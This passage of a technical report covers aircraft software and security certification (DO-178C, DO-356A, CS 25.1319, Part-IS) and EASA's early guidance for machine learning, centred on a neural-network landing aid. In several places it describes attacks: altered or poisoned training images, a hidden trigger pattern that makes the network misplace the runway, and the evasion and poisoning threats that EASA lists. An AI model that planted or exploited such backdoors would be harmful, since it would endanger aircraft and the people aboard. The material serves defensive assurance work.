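According to Blecken and colleagues, 32 of the 39 objectives in DO-356A apply to individual software or hardware items. DO-178C evidence can satisfy some of these, but only if the developers considered IUEI when producing it. The table compares the main activities, using details from Torens, Butcher, and Blecken and colleagues. The last column is an inference from their accounts.

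| Activity | DO-178C | Security standards | Can DO-178C evidence support a SAL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Five, including the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, plus a summary | A little, through cross-references |
| Requirements | Two levels, with traceability | Also assumptions, interfaces, and resistance to bypassing and tampering | Yes, with additions |
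| Design | Software architecture | Also the elements that implement security measures | Yes, with additions |
| Coding | Coding standard | Security coding standard | Yes, if the standard covers security |
| Requirements-based testing | Normal and abnormal conditions | The same, including deliberate interference | Yes, with additional cases |
| Search for vulnerabilities | No corresponding activity | Vulnerability identification and refutation | No |
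| Independence | 30 objectives at level A, 18 at B, 5 at C, 2 at D | Two certification plans at SAL 3 | Partly |
| Configuration control | Baselines, change control, archives | Some further guidance | Mostly |
| Tool qualification | Five levels, from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5 | TQL-5 suggested for tools that look for vulnerabilities | Partly |

Torens notes that DO-356A explains how to augment an existing development process and marks the security-specific objectives. A manufacturer therefore does not have to write every requirement or run every test twice. Blecken and colleagues point out that the applicant may still have to supply additional security evidence, even where the objectives overlap.

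For requirements, the additional work is mainly asking how someone could get around them. A signature check may be correct but useless if a maintenance command can switch it off. For code, developers can extend their existing coding standard. Butcher suggests basing the additions on an ISO technical report that identifies risky constructs in each programming language and offers safer alternatives.

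The usefulness of ordinary tests depends on how engineers word the requirement. Testers can check that the loader rejects a package with an invalid signature, because a manageable set of cases represents that requirement. No such set can represent a requirement that nobody can ever load unauthorised software. Butcher expects normal verification methods to work for the first kind of requirement, while negative requirements like the second may need refutation techniques.

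Independence under DO-178C means that someone other than the developer does the verification. This reduces the chance that two people will make the same mistake, but both may still consider only whether the software meets its requirements. Torens found no specific requirement in either family of standards for the qualifications of the people doing the work, so a reviewer could satisfy the independence rule without knowing anything about attacks.

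Configuration control may rely on checks that detect only accidental changes. A common 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases, but someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature prevents this as long as the signing key remains secret.

Tool qualification has a similar weakness. A development tool can introduce an error into the airborne software, so tools that need qualification must meet stricter levels as the software level rises, from TQL-4 at level D to TQL-1 at level A, according to EASA's guidance on DO-178C. Qualification gives confidence only in the genuine tool, so the manufacturer also has to secure the computers on which it builds software, to stop an attacker from replacing the compiler with an altered copy.

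### The loader from requirements to tests

Under EASA's guidance, software that mechanics load in the field must be protected against corruption and partial loading. There must also be a way to verify the installed part number, and the design must prevent anyone from inadvertently enabling loading during cruise or another critical phase. The wording mostly concerns unintentional errors and faults. The table adds the signature requirement and uses illustrative tests to show how testing against each requirement differs from trying to defeat it.

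| Requirement | Tests against the requirement | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any package without a valid manufacturer's signature | Try valid, unsigned, wrongly signed and slightly altered packages | Send malformed signature data, or swap the package after the check |
| Refuse to load software in flight | Request loading in every phase of flight | Forge the signal that the aircraft is on the ground |
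| Recover from an interrupted load | Cut the power at each stage | Use repeated interruptions to mix versions or restore a vulnerable one |
| Report the installed part number | Compare the reported number with the package | Make altered software report the genuine number |

Developers can use the middle column, with its traceability and coverage results, as evidence for both level B and SAL 3. The last column has no equivalent in DO-178C. Ordinary tests miss, for example, an attack that swaps the package after the check. The loader might read the package from the laptop once to check the signature and again to install it. Every test with an uncompromised laptop would succeed, but a compromised one could supply the genuine package for the check and an altered one for installation. The solution is to copy the package into the aircraft's own memory before checking it, which gives the developers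 a new requirement to implement and test.

EASA's guidance on security risk assessment makes a similar division. It calls for analysis, inspections, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing wherever a risk needs mitigation, and for testing from an adversary's perspective "when necessary". An applicant would struggle to argue that adversarial testing is unnecessary for a measure at SAL 3.

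### Why a DAL cannot replace a SAL

Level B and SAL 3 are not equivalent, even though severity determines both the usual DAL and the minimum SAL. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*. They distinguish the effectiveness of a security measure, which is how well it protects when it works properly, from its conformity, which is the confidence that it works as intended. A measure can have either property without the other. For example, a thick door with a badly fitted lock is strong in design but unreliable in practice.

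Their examples use the security levels in the 2010 edition of DO-326, which rose from E to A the more a measure reduced the likelihood of an attack. One measure guards against a catastrophic effect, so it receives DAL A. It receives only security level D because the attack was already unlikely and the measure has to reduce its likelihood by just one step, from extremely remote to extremely improbable. Another measure guards against a hazardous effect and reduces the likelihood by three steps, from frequent to extremely remote, so it receives DAL B and security level B.

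Blanquart and colleagues proposed deriving the required conformity from the safety level and assessing effectiveness separately, from the threats. DO-356A later adopted a broadly similar approach, with a SAL that depends on severity and a separate score for the difficulty of an attack. This makes the SAL more like the DAL, but several differences remain.

Since a SAL applies to the security measure, it can be much stricter than the DAL of the equipment that contains the measure. Suppose a gateway separates the cabin network from the avionics. If it stops working, passengers lose their moving map. This has no safety effect, which suggests level E. If an attacker gets through the gateway, the effect could be hazardous, which requires SAL 3. DO-178C has no objectives at level E, so the gateway would have no development evidence to reuse. Blanquart and colleagues consider it inconsistent to combine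 high effectiveness with low development assurance, since a faulty implementation would destroy the protection. They suggest giving the highest DAL to the most effective security function.

Conversely, level A flight-control software may have met all 71 DO-178C objectives without anyone having tried to attack it. Evidence that it met them doesn't replace the search for vulnerabilities that a SAL requires.

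A security assurance level (SAL) does not automatically carry over from one aircraft to another. Under EASA's guidance on security risk assessment, an equipment maker may assign SALs to the security measures in a product it submits for separate approval, but whether an aircraft manufacturer can take credit for them depends on the aircraft's risk assessment. The same gateway could be adequate in an aircraft with one wireless link but inadequate in another where it protects a more critical system.

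### Security patches and re-verification

Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the library that the loader uses to check signatures, and the fix is a single line of code. Before changing approved software, the developers must carry out a change impact analysis. EASA's guidance on DO-178C says this analysis should cover the requirements, design, code, interfaces, processor, tools and configuration data, including parts that the change affects indirectly. The developers then repeat any verification that the analysis shows is necessary.

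Even a one-line patch to the loader may require a lot of work. If the original compiler is no longer available, a newer one may produce different machine code for the entire loader, and the developers would have to assess those changes too. Meanwhile, the flaw is public and attackers can use it. However, the delay helps avoid a hurried patch that could stop the loader from working or introduce a worse error.

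Butcher recognises that fixing a bug may be infeasible once software is in service. The manufacturer then needs a convincing argument that nobody can exploit the bug in a way that endangers the aircraft. This is hard to argue for a published flaw in a signature check. A better temporary solution might be to disable wireless loading and have two mechanics verify each package from a secured computer. When a new threat creates an unacceptable risk, EASA expects the manufacturer to notify operators and the authority in a timely manner and tell them how to mitigate the risk.

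A change analysis designed for safety can also miss security effects. For example, opening a diagnostic port may leave every flight function unchanged but give attackers a new way in. In a report on security change impact analysis, AIA (2022) said guidance should identify the security effects of a change, classify the change, and show which areas need further work. It should also fit the US rule for classifying design changes. AIA handed the task of developing this guidance to the committees responsible for DO-326A.

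DO-178C does not cover cases where an aircraft becomes less secure without any change to its software. For example, a new attack technique may suddenly make an old signature algorithm easy to defeat. A software change analysis will not detect this, because it begins only when someone proposes a change. EASA's security guidance covers such cases by requiring manufacturers to assess threats they did not foresee in earlier risk assessments.

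Designers can make future patches easier by isolating the security code from the rest of the loader. If they can show that a change to that code cannot affect the other parts, they have less to reverify. The isolation needs its own evidence, but the manufacturer can prepare that evidence before anyone discovers a flaw.

### Protections that remove a function

A security measure can also endanger the aircraft when there is no attack. For example, if the manufacturer's signing certificate expires, the loader may reject a genuine update that corrects a safety problem. AIA (2020) describes the existing signing systems as somewhat complex and notes that they require continuing IT support. Losing that support could leave an airline unable to install software.

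Designers of the landing aid's monitor face a similar choice. The monitor can remove doubtful guidance from the display, which turns a potentially hazardous error into a loss of function that Durand and colleagues class as major. In their notional table, the limit for failing to detect the runway is one in 10,000 approaches. A monitor that wrongly removed good guidance once in 1,000 approaches would, on its own, fail at ten times that limit. If the designers made it less sensitive, it would let more false guidance through.

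An attacker may also trigger the protection on purpose. Someone who cannot produce convincing false guidance might still disturb the camera feed enough to blank the display on every approach. The false-alarm rate measured in normal flights does not predict how often this will happen. Security engineers therefore have to send each proposed measure back to the safety assessors, with a list of the ways it could fail or be deliberately triggered. Blanquart and colleagues include this check in their combined process, and also check how safety measures affect security.

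The safe response often depends on what the aircraft is doing. The loader can refuse a suspicious package while the aircraft is parked, because the installed version remains available. A flight-control computer cannot stop accepting commands during landing. Removing the landing aid's guidance is acceptable only because the pilot can see the runway and continue without it. If the manufacturer later connected the aid to an autopilot, this response would need a new assessment.

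### What DO-178C does with a trained network

Everything so far applies to software that programmers write, including the code that runs the landing aid's neural networks, but the networks' weights are harder to classify.

If developers write the weights into the source code as constants, the weights become part of the executable program. Reviewers would then have to trace each weight to a requirement, which is impossible.

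The model file looks more like what DO-178C calls a parameter data item, a separate file, such as a configuration table or database, that influences the software without changing the executable code. A reviewer can compare each runway length in a database with an official chart, but has no such reference for each weight in a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reject treating the model file as a parameter data item because DO-178C requires verification of all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. They consider that practical for small sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

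One proposed alternative is to treat the trained model as a design. Training takes place at the system level, before the software process begins. The trained model then serves as the low-level requirements, and programmers write code that carries out its calculations. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, allows a similar approach for conventional design models. Engineers still write the model's requirements in words, and testers can check the finished software against them.

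This works at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every applicable objective. It doesn't solve the problem for the landing aid, because at level B developers would have to show that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and that the tests cover them. Dmitriev and colleagues found that human reviewers can't do this for a model they don't understand.

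If training happens before the software process begins, DO-178C does not cover the training images, the training program or the attack in scenario A. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers can still meet the configuration management objectives for machine-learning data at any level. Durand and colleagues recommend recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, for every image and label. With such records, developers can prove which images they used, but not that the images were free of tampering when they entered the archive.

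Structural coverage offers little help, as a single artificial neuron shows. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The code contains one decision, which is whether the sum is positive. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, the inputs (1, 1) give a sum of 2 and (−1, −1) give −2, so two tests cover both outcomes. If an attacker changes w₁ to 3, the sums become 4 and −4, so the coverage is the same even though the neuron behaves differently.

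A network repeats this calculation many times for each image, so one image usually produces both outcomes. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input achieved 100% code coverage. Coverage is still useful for finding unused code in the program that runs the network.

Requirements-based tests do examine the weights, because they compare the network's answers with the real position of the runway. Their weakness is the choice of images. Suppose the network works correctly unless a particular pattern appears beside the runway, in which case it places the runway too close. If the pattern occurs by chance in one image in a million, a test with 10,000 independent images has only about a 1% chance of including it:

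1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

Adding more ordinary images does not help if an attacker chooses a pattern that never occurs naturally. Trying every possible image is infeasible. EASA's example uses colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, so the number of possible images has nearly 1.9 million digits.

Durand and colleagues avoid the traceability problem by treating the network as a black box and estimating how often it fails. In simplified form, the estimate adds up the failures in each operating condition c, weighted by how often the condition occurs:

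P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

This weighting is reasonable for accidental errors, since a failure that occurs only in very rare weather contributes little to the total risk. But it can underestimate the risk from an attack, because a pattern that never appears in normal operation has P(c) = 0 and adds nothing to the estimate, even if the network fails every time an attacker uses it.

Refutation is meant to find behaviour of this kind, but the usual methods need adapting. A fuzzer typically detects an error when the program crashes or misuses memory. A network that misplaces a runway can return an ordinary set of coordinates without doing either. To detect the error, testers need to know the runway's true position in every image they manipulate. They also need some idea of which manipulations an attacker might choose.

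## Security becomes a certification requirement, 2019 to 2026

For more than a decade after the Boeing 787, neither the FAA nor EASA had a general rule on aircraft security. Both agencies instead wrote special conditions for individual projects. The FAA issued 68 of them between 2013 and 2022, according to its proposal for a general rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). EASA adopted permanent requirements in 2020, but the FAA's rule was still a proposal in July 2026.

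### From special conditions to CS 25.1319

The American special conditions generally required an applicant to show that the design isolated the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access or protected them against it, that it prevented malicious and inadvertent changes to the systems needed for safe flight, and that procedures would keep these protections in place. At first, the FAA described acceptable ways of meeting these conditions in issue papers, which track technical questions within a single project. After RTCA published DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356, manufacturers wanted to use those standards instead.

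In December 2014 the FAA asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee for recommendations because it had noticed that criteria written project by project could differ between aircraft and from foreign authorities' criteria. The committee formed a working group of American and international experts, including EASA representatives. The group submitted unanimous recommendations in August 2016.

The group proposed a rule of two paragraphs. The first requires applicants to protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from IUEI that may harm safety, by showing that they have identified, assessed and mitigated the risks "as necessary". They must consider these systems "separately and in relation to other systems", because an attack can spread from one to another. The second requires applicants to provide the procedures and instructions that operators need to maintain the protections.

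EASA published its proposal in February 2019 and completed the change in July 2020 with Decision 2020/006/R. According to the FAA, EASA adopted the group's wording directly. The requirement for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1319. The same decision added security provisions for small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines, propellers and separately approved equipment. The European scheme therefore covers the landing aid described earlier, which is meant for small private aircraft, even though CS 25.1319 does not apply to it.

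The words "as necessary" in CS 25.1319 resolved an old argument in Airbus's favour. Like Airbus's proposal for the 787, the rule relies on a risk assessment and does not require applicants to prevent every malicious change. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of that assessment.

### The product information security risk assessment

EASA's AMC 20-42 provides a method for judging risk, which CS 25.1319 lacks. Under it, applicants carry out a product information security risk assessment (PISRA) that covers the steps described earlier.

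AMC 20-42 recognises the industry standards as a way to do the work the rule requires, and they correspond closely to its two paragraphs. For the first paragraph, an applicant can use DO-326A to decide which activities and documents are needed, and DO-356A for methods such as scoring attacks, assigning SALs and carrying out refutation. For the second, DO-355 describes what the manufacturer must hand over and what the airline must then do.

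The instructions matter because a protection can be inadequate or lapse long after certification. In February 2026 the FAA ordered owners of certain Bombardier aeroplanes to install locking features on network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). Canada's aviation authority had issued a directive thirteen months earlier. Although the locks are physical, the threat is IUEI because an intruder would use the interface to reach the network electronically.

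### The American proposal

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to consider revising its certification rules in line with the working group's recommendations. The agency's proposal, published on 21 August 2024, would add section 25.1319 for large aeroplanes and matching paragraphs for engine and propeller controls.

The American text differs slightly from the working group's. Applicants would have to assess the risks from "all" IUEI and mitigate them as necessary for "safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness". The text's opening sentence limits this duty to interactions that may harm safety, and the FAA confirms that limit in its explanation, although "functionality" read alone might seem to include functions unrelated to safety.

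The explanation reopens the question that "as necessary" had seemed to settle, because the FAA expects applicants would generally have to show that the design "prevents malicious changes to" the systems required for safe operation. This wording is close to that of the old special conditions. The agency also expects applicants to analyse the likelihood that someone will exploit a vulnerability, whereas EASA's guidance refers to the difficulty of an attack. An applicant can probably satisfy both with one DO-356A assessment, since the FAA says existing methods of compliance would continue.

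The FAA said the rule would save time without changing the level of safety. It estimated that each special condition takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs $13,498. Another 68 over ten years would cost about $918,000 before discounting, or about $92,000 a year. Manufacturers might save more, but the FAA had no figures for their savings and asked the industry to provide them.

The industry reaction reported in AIN's *cybersecurity takes step forward* (2025) was favourable. Hennig told the magazine that the proposal was "an efficiency rule" that would codify existing practice, and that manufacturers already had plenty of experience with the technical work. In May 2024, Congress had given the FAA's head sole authority to make cybersecurity rules for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, according to Jones Day's *United States Zeroes In on Aviation Cybersecurity With FAA Reauthorization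 Act Updates* (2024), so manufacturers need not expect a second set of design rules from another American agency.

Even so, the rule made slow progress. On 1 June 2026 the FAA published special conditions for a Honeywell modification that could give outside networks more access to the Boeing 757-200. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In mid-July, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, still discussed what the rule would do "if finalized in its current state". The United States therefore still relied on special conditions six years after EASA had replaced its own.

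The delay probably has little effect on how well new airliners are protected. Under the existing procedure, applicants submit a risk assessment for each special condition, FAA engineers review the architecture, and the agency approves the test plans before it examines the results. GAO found that both this procedure and the proposed rule matched the main federal and industry practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. GAO compared the procedures but did not test how well any aircraft resists attack.

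Experience in service also does not show how well the protections work. GAO knew of no reported successful cyberattack on avionics. The FAA's safety monitoring had received three reports of cyber-related problems, and officials said that none involved IUEI. The lack of known attacks may mean that the protections are effective or that few capable people have tried to defeat them.

### DO-326B and the edition that regulators recognise

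While the American rule was pending, the standards committees revised the process document as DO-326B (ED-202B). Goebel (2024), in *New Publication*, dates its European release to 17 October 2024, but EUROCAE's page on the working group's projects, *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security*, gives 30 September.

EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024) is a modest revision. The updates it lists are better discussions of the security process and change impact analysis, and a new questionnaire about the impact of changes. AIA had asked for guidance on the security effects of changes, and the questionnaire should help with cases such as the diagnostic port mentioned earlier.

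DO-326B supersedes DO-326A but leaves DO-356A in force. Applicants therefore have a process document from 2024 and a methods document from 2018 that was written to accompany DO-326A. The committees were drafting a change to DO-356A, with a target date of September 2025. In July 2026, EUROCAE's collection of answers to industry questions still referred to DO-356A. According to Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, the collection covers using DO-356A with DO-326B.

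EASA's AMC 20-42 does not yet recognise the new edition, DO-326B. Papageorgiou, writing on the agency's website, lists the recognised standards as DO-326A, DO-356A and DO-355A. An applicant who prefers DO-326B should get EASA's agreement first, because the new edition lacks the advance acceptance that comes with an AMC. This is unlikely to be difficult if the changes are mostly clarifications.

The FAA is less exact about editions. Its proposal, which predates DO-326B, refers to DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356 without edition letters. GAO reports that the FAA accepts security standards from RTCA and from ASTM, another standards body, as means of complying with special conditions. In practice, an American applicant would name the edition in its certification plan and ask the FAA to approve it.

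### Part-IS and the duties of organisations

CS 25.1319 applies to a design, but an attacker may find it easier to break into the company that creates the design. Part-IS (Part Information Security) addresses that risk through two European regulations, which bind organisations directly and do not depend on a certification basis. EASA gives the dates from which they apply, and its *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2023) lists the organisations affected.

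| Regulation | Applicable since | Main organisations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated Regulation 2022/1645 | 16 October 2025 | Design and production organisations, aerodrome operators, apron management services |
| Implementing Regulation 2023/203 | 22 February 2026 | Airlines, maintenance and airworthiness management organisations, training organisations, simulator operators, aeromedical centres, air traffic services, drone traffic services, aviation authorities including EASA |

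The two regulations differ mainly in which organisations they cover, and EASA describes its guidance for organisations under each as almost identical. Some organisations that work only on light aircraft are exempt.

Each organisation must run an information security management system, a set of policies, responsibilities and routines for controlling risks to its information. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) divides this into tasks for design and production companies. A company first identifies everything attackers could reach, including its connections with other organisations, then assesses the risks to aviation safety and treats the unacceptable ones. After that, it must detect security events, respond to incidents, report them outside the company, correct any failings the authority finds, and check its own compliance. It also needs competent staff and a process for improving the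 system.

Jean-Paul Moreaux of EASA, who had worked at Airbus and chaired the European committee behind DO-326A, described Part-IS as a safety regulation at EASA's *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025). He said it adds one more cause of unsafe events for organisations to consider but sets no new safety requirements. Theft of a design company's payroll data would therefore matter under Part-IS only if the intrusion could also affect aviation safety.

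The next table compares the duties under Part-IS with those under the product rules.

| | Product rules, such as CS 25.1319 | Part-IS |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Applicant for approval of a design | Approved organisation, or aviation authority |
| What needs protection | Equipment, systems and networks of the aircraft | Computer systems and data used for civil aviation |
| How to judge a risk | Severity and difficulty of attack | Severity and potential for the attack to occur |
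| Main evidence | PISRA, tests, instructions for operators | Risk assessments, procedures, incident records, compliance checks |
| Timing | Before approval, with reassessment as threats change | Continuously while the organisation is subject to the rules |

Product assessors prefer to rate the difficulty of an attack, but the guidance on Part-IS uses likelihood. Under that guidance, safety assessors give security staff a target likelihood for a successful compromise, the security staff report the likelihood they have achieved, and they repeat the exchange until the safety risk is acceptable. The product assessors' reasons for preferring difficulty apply equally to an attack on an office network. EASA partly allows for this by telling both sides to consider how uncertain the estimate is. Even so, a company that copies a score from one kind of assessment into the other may be comparing difficulty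 with likelihood.

### Training on owned or rented computers

A company that trains a neural network for an aircraft has to protect the training computers as well as the finished product. For the landing aid, the product assessment clearly covers the equipment on board. An attacker could alter the runway images on the training computers, which are not aircraft equipment and may be in an ordinary office.

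Altering the images arguably counts as IUEI, because the definition includes unauthorised modification of information, so a careful applicant would include it as a threat scenario in the PISRA. But the product rule alone gives EASA little control over how the training computers are run day to day, such as who has an administrator's password or whether anyone reads the access logs. Part-IS covers those matters if the company holds a European design approval and is not exempt.

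Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to open the image store two months before the aircraft is certified. Under Part-IS, the company should detect the intrusion, assess whether it could affect safety, and report it if so. Under the product rules, the company must decide whether the trained model is still acceptable evidence for certification. Changing the password resolves the incident on the office network but doesn't correct any model already trained on altered images. The security staff therefore have to tell the certification engineers which files the intruder could have changed and when.

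Renting computers adds a supplier that probably holds no aviation approval. EASA's guidance tells the company to manage its supply chain and contracted services throughout the life of each asset. In practice, the company would need to know who at the provider can access the images and weights, whether it can obtain the access records, and how quickly the provider will report a breach. It may have little bargaining power over a large provider. If it cannot get satisfactory terms, it could keep the master copy of the data on its own computers and check every file that returns from the rented ones. These checks would reveal altered images but not whether the training program had run as intended.

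DO-355A applies the same principle to aircraft in service. Under its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, an organisation that subcontracts an activity remains responsible for aircraft information security.

A start-up that trains models but holds no aviation approval falls outside Part-IS. Its customer, the approved design organisation, must identify its connection with the start-up as a source of risk and set suitable contract terms. An American developer without a European approval would generally be in the same position. The FAA's proposal contains no comparable duty for the whole organisation, but it would require engine and propeller makers to provide secure procedures for transferring software and data between aircraft and ground systems. EASA's machine learning guidance adds organisational objectives to the Part-IS requirements.

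### Cost, duplication and transatlantic differences

Small companies have worried most about the cost of Part-IS. At the EASA workshop, Dan Banja, vice-president of a European association of general aviation businesses, asked how small and medium-sized firms could fit into the scheme. Among other complaints, he said these firms did not know the guidelines authorities would use to supervise them.

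EASA says the management system should be in proportion to the organisation. Its 2025 guidance bases this on how complex the company and its computer systems are, and how much the safety of other organisations depends on the company. A company that poses no information security risk to safety can apply for a derogation, which releases it from most of the requirements. It must support the application with a risk assessment, and it cannot ask for exemption from individual articles. It must keep basic protections and watch for changes that would weaken the case for the derogation.

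This will help a small workshop more than a small developer of machine learning. A ten-person company that trains the neural network for a landing aid has a simple organisation, but an error introduced on its computers could reach every aircraft that uses the product, so it could hardly claim to pose no risk. EASA's approach is defensible on safety grounds, since attackers have no reason to spare small companies, but it places a heavy burden per employee on such firms.

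Moreaux argued that Part-IS does not duplicate ISO/IEC 27001, the general international standard for information security management, because the ISO method does not consider how information security and aviation safety affect each other. EASA's guidance maps the tasks in Part-IS to the ISO clauses so that companies that already hold an ISO certificate can reuse their existing work. Secondo Mona, an Italian maker of fuel systems with about 340 employees, did so. It already had the certificate and a safety management system, so it added the new provisions to its existing manuals and extended its safety reporting form to security. Its account to the workshop suggests that a well-prepared company can manage the overlap, but it gives no costs, and a firm without either system would have much more to do.

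The remaining differences between American and European standards mostly concern smaller aircraft. Where the standards for large aeroplanes differ, a manufacturer that wants approval in both places must meet both standards or negotiate an exception. The FAA presents its proposed rule as the solution, but the rule does not cover small aeroplanes or helicopters, for which EASA already has specific provisions.

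The FAA considers its existing rules sufficient for these aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that section 25.1309 is inadequate for large aeroplanes, because the helicopter rules it relies on include the corresponding sections 27.1309 and 29.1309. However, the working group had mainly recommended policy changes for small aircraft, not new regulations, which supports the FAA's position. The FAA also attributes the wider European scope to an EU policy of imposing cybersecurity requirements on all industries.

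EASA and FAA requirements may differ less in practice than in law. AIA expected American applicants for small aeroplanes and helicopters to be able to use either the RTCA standards or ASTM's F3532, once ASTM had updated it in 2025. F3532, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, cites AMC 20-42, DO-326A and DO-356A, but warns applicants to ask their authority whether it accepts the practice. The makers of the landing aid could therefore prepare one security assessment for both markets if they first agree on the method with EASA and the FAA.

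## EASA's first security objectives for machine learning, 2020 to 2024

CS 25.1319 and Part-IS apply to machine learning as they do to any other technology, but neither explains how to protect a set of training images or a neural network. EASA approached the subject through joint studies with Daedalean, which developed the landing aid. The first study, "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN), appeared in 2020. EASA later used it mainly for questions about accidental error, such as how well results on a limited set of images predict results in flight, and how much a model changes when a few training examples change.

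EASA then published a concept paper in two issues. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) dates Issue 1 to December 2021 and the public consultation on a draft of Issue 2 to February 2023. EASA (2024) published the final Issue 2 in March 2024. Issue 1 covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, as the landing aid does. Issue 2 adds Level 2 AI, which can take decisions under human oversight.

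The papers are not binding in general, but EASA can make their objectives binding on an applicant by writing them into the special conditions for a project. It was already doing this by May 2023.

The agency also limits how critical the first applications may be. In Issue 1, EASA only anticipated a restriction on machine learning in items at DAL A or B. In Issue 2, EASA states that it will initially accept no such items, because it has little experience with the guidance and lacks means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. The networks in EASA's own example, the landing aid, would not qualify if false guidance were classed as hazardous, which normally calls for level B. The applicant would then have to justify a less severe classification. Adding a conventional monitor might not be enough, because EASA also does not let applicants reduce the assurance level for items inside the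 machine-learning part of a system.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that descends from requirements to code and rises through testing back to the requirements. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because training adds a second descent and climb. In the first descent, developers move from requirements through data to training, and in the first climb they verify the trained model. In the second descent, they turn the model into airborne software, and in the second climb they verify the result on the aircraft's processor. The conventional parts of the system go through the V at the same time.

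**Requirements.** Developers first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the machine-learning part has to perform. For the landing aid, this might include distance to the runway, the sun's height, camera contrast and blur from vibration. Developers also write security requirements and set standards for the data, including its origin, label accuracy and protection from corruption. EASA wants any derived requirements to go back to the system engineers and specifically mentions the safety assessment, but not the security assessment. Applicants therefore have to add the security review themselves, as under DO-178C.

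**Data management.** Developers collect, label and clean the images, then divide them into three sets: a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to compare candidate models, and a test set for the final check. They should be able to trace every image to its source and reproduce every operation on it. If the images come from outside the company, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage as their origin, provided the applicant explains how the data was managed before then. An attacker could therefore alter the data before full traceability begins.

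Developers can judge whether the data is complete by dividing each operating condition into intervals and counting the images in every combination of intervals. Six conditions with ten intervals each give a million combinations, so even a large collection will probably leave some empty. EASA reports that MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, found that such assessments need several methods and a lot of expert judgement. Counting images also does not reveal sabotage, because an image with a falsely marked runway counts the same as a correct one.

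**Training.** Before training, developers choose the type of model and its settings, and identify the hardware and software they will use. They should qualify this environment to the extent that they rely on it for evidence. They then train the model, evaluate it on the validation set and repeat until it performs well enough. EASA does not accept models that continue learning in service, which removes one opportunity for an attacker to influence a model.

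Developers should also provide a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a model's error in development, E_in, and its expected error in operation, E_out. The bound has a tolerance ε and a small probability δ of being wrong:

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

EASA gives a classic formula for the size of the gap, where N is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the model family:

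gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

If d is one million and N is ten million, the right-hand side is about 0.55. A model with a 1% error rate in development could have a 56% error rate in flight and still satisfy the bound. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images. The first study with Daedalean also found that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

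For this reason, EASA also suggests bounds based on a large separate test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independent test images are enough to show that the gap is below about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, if each answer is scored as right or wrong. Both approaches assume that the images in flight come from the same distribution as those in development, which is not true when an attacker chooses the image.

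During model verification, developers run the trained model on the test set and report its performance to the safety assessors. They also check its stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and its robustness in snow, fog and conditions outside the design domain. EASA includes adversarial test cases at this stage. If developers change the model after seeing the results, they may need a new test set because the old one is no longer independent of the design.

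During implementation, the developers freeze the model, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the rest into a format the aircraft's processor can use. They identify the tools for each conversion and confirm that the model's behaviour has not changed beyond the agreed tolerances. They can then use DO-178C for the program that runs the model. EASA expects to need further guidance for graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict.

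**Inference verification and integration.** The developers repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model, first alone and then on the target computer with the real camera or a representative interface. For the robustness tests, EASA lists extreme conditions and inputs outside the design domain, but not the adversarial cases it asked for earlier. A careful applicant would repeat the adversarial cases too, since conversion could change how the network responds to them.

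Finally, the developers check that the verification was complete. EASA asks them to evaluate performance for every pair of operating conditions. With six conditions and ten intervals each, there are 15 pairs and 1,500 combinations to cover instead of a million. This is much more practical, but it can miss errors that occur only when three or more conditions are unusual at once, which an attacker may be able to arrange.

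### Three objectives for attacks

Section C.2.3 of the concept paper deals with attacks, whereas learning assurance deals mostly with mistakes. In this section, EASA applies AMC 20-42 to machine learning and adds three objectives that follow the same sequence of assessing risks, reducing them and checking the result. For each objective, EASA describes anticipated means of compliance, which are methods it expects could satisfy the objective but has not yet formally adopted.

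| Objective | What the applicant should do | Anticipated means | Basis in AMC 20-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-01 | Identify security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning | Consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks | PISRA |
| IS-02 | Document how it will mitigate the machine-learning risks | Add controls specific to machine learning to the existing ones | Reducing risks until they are acceptable |
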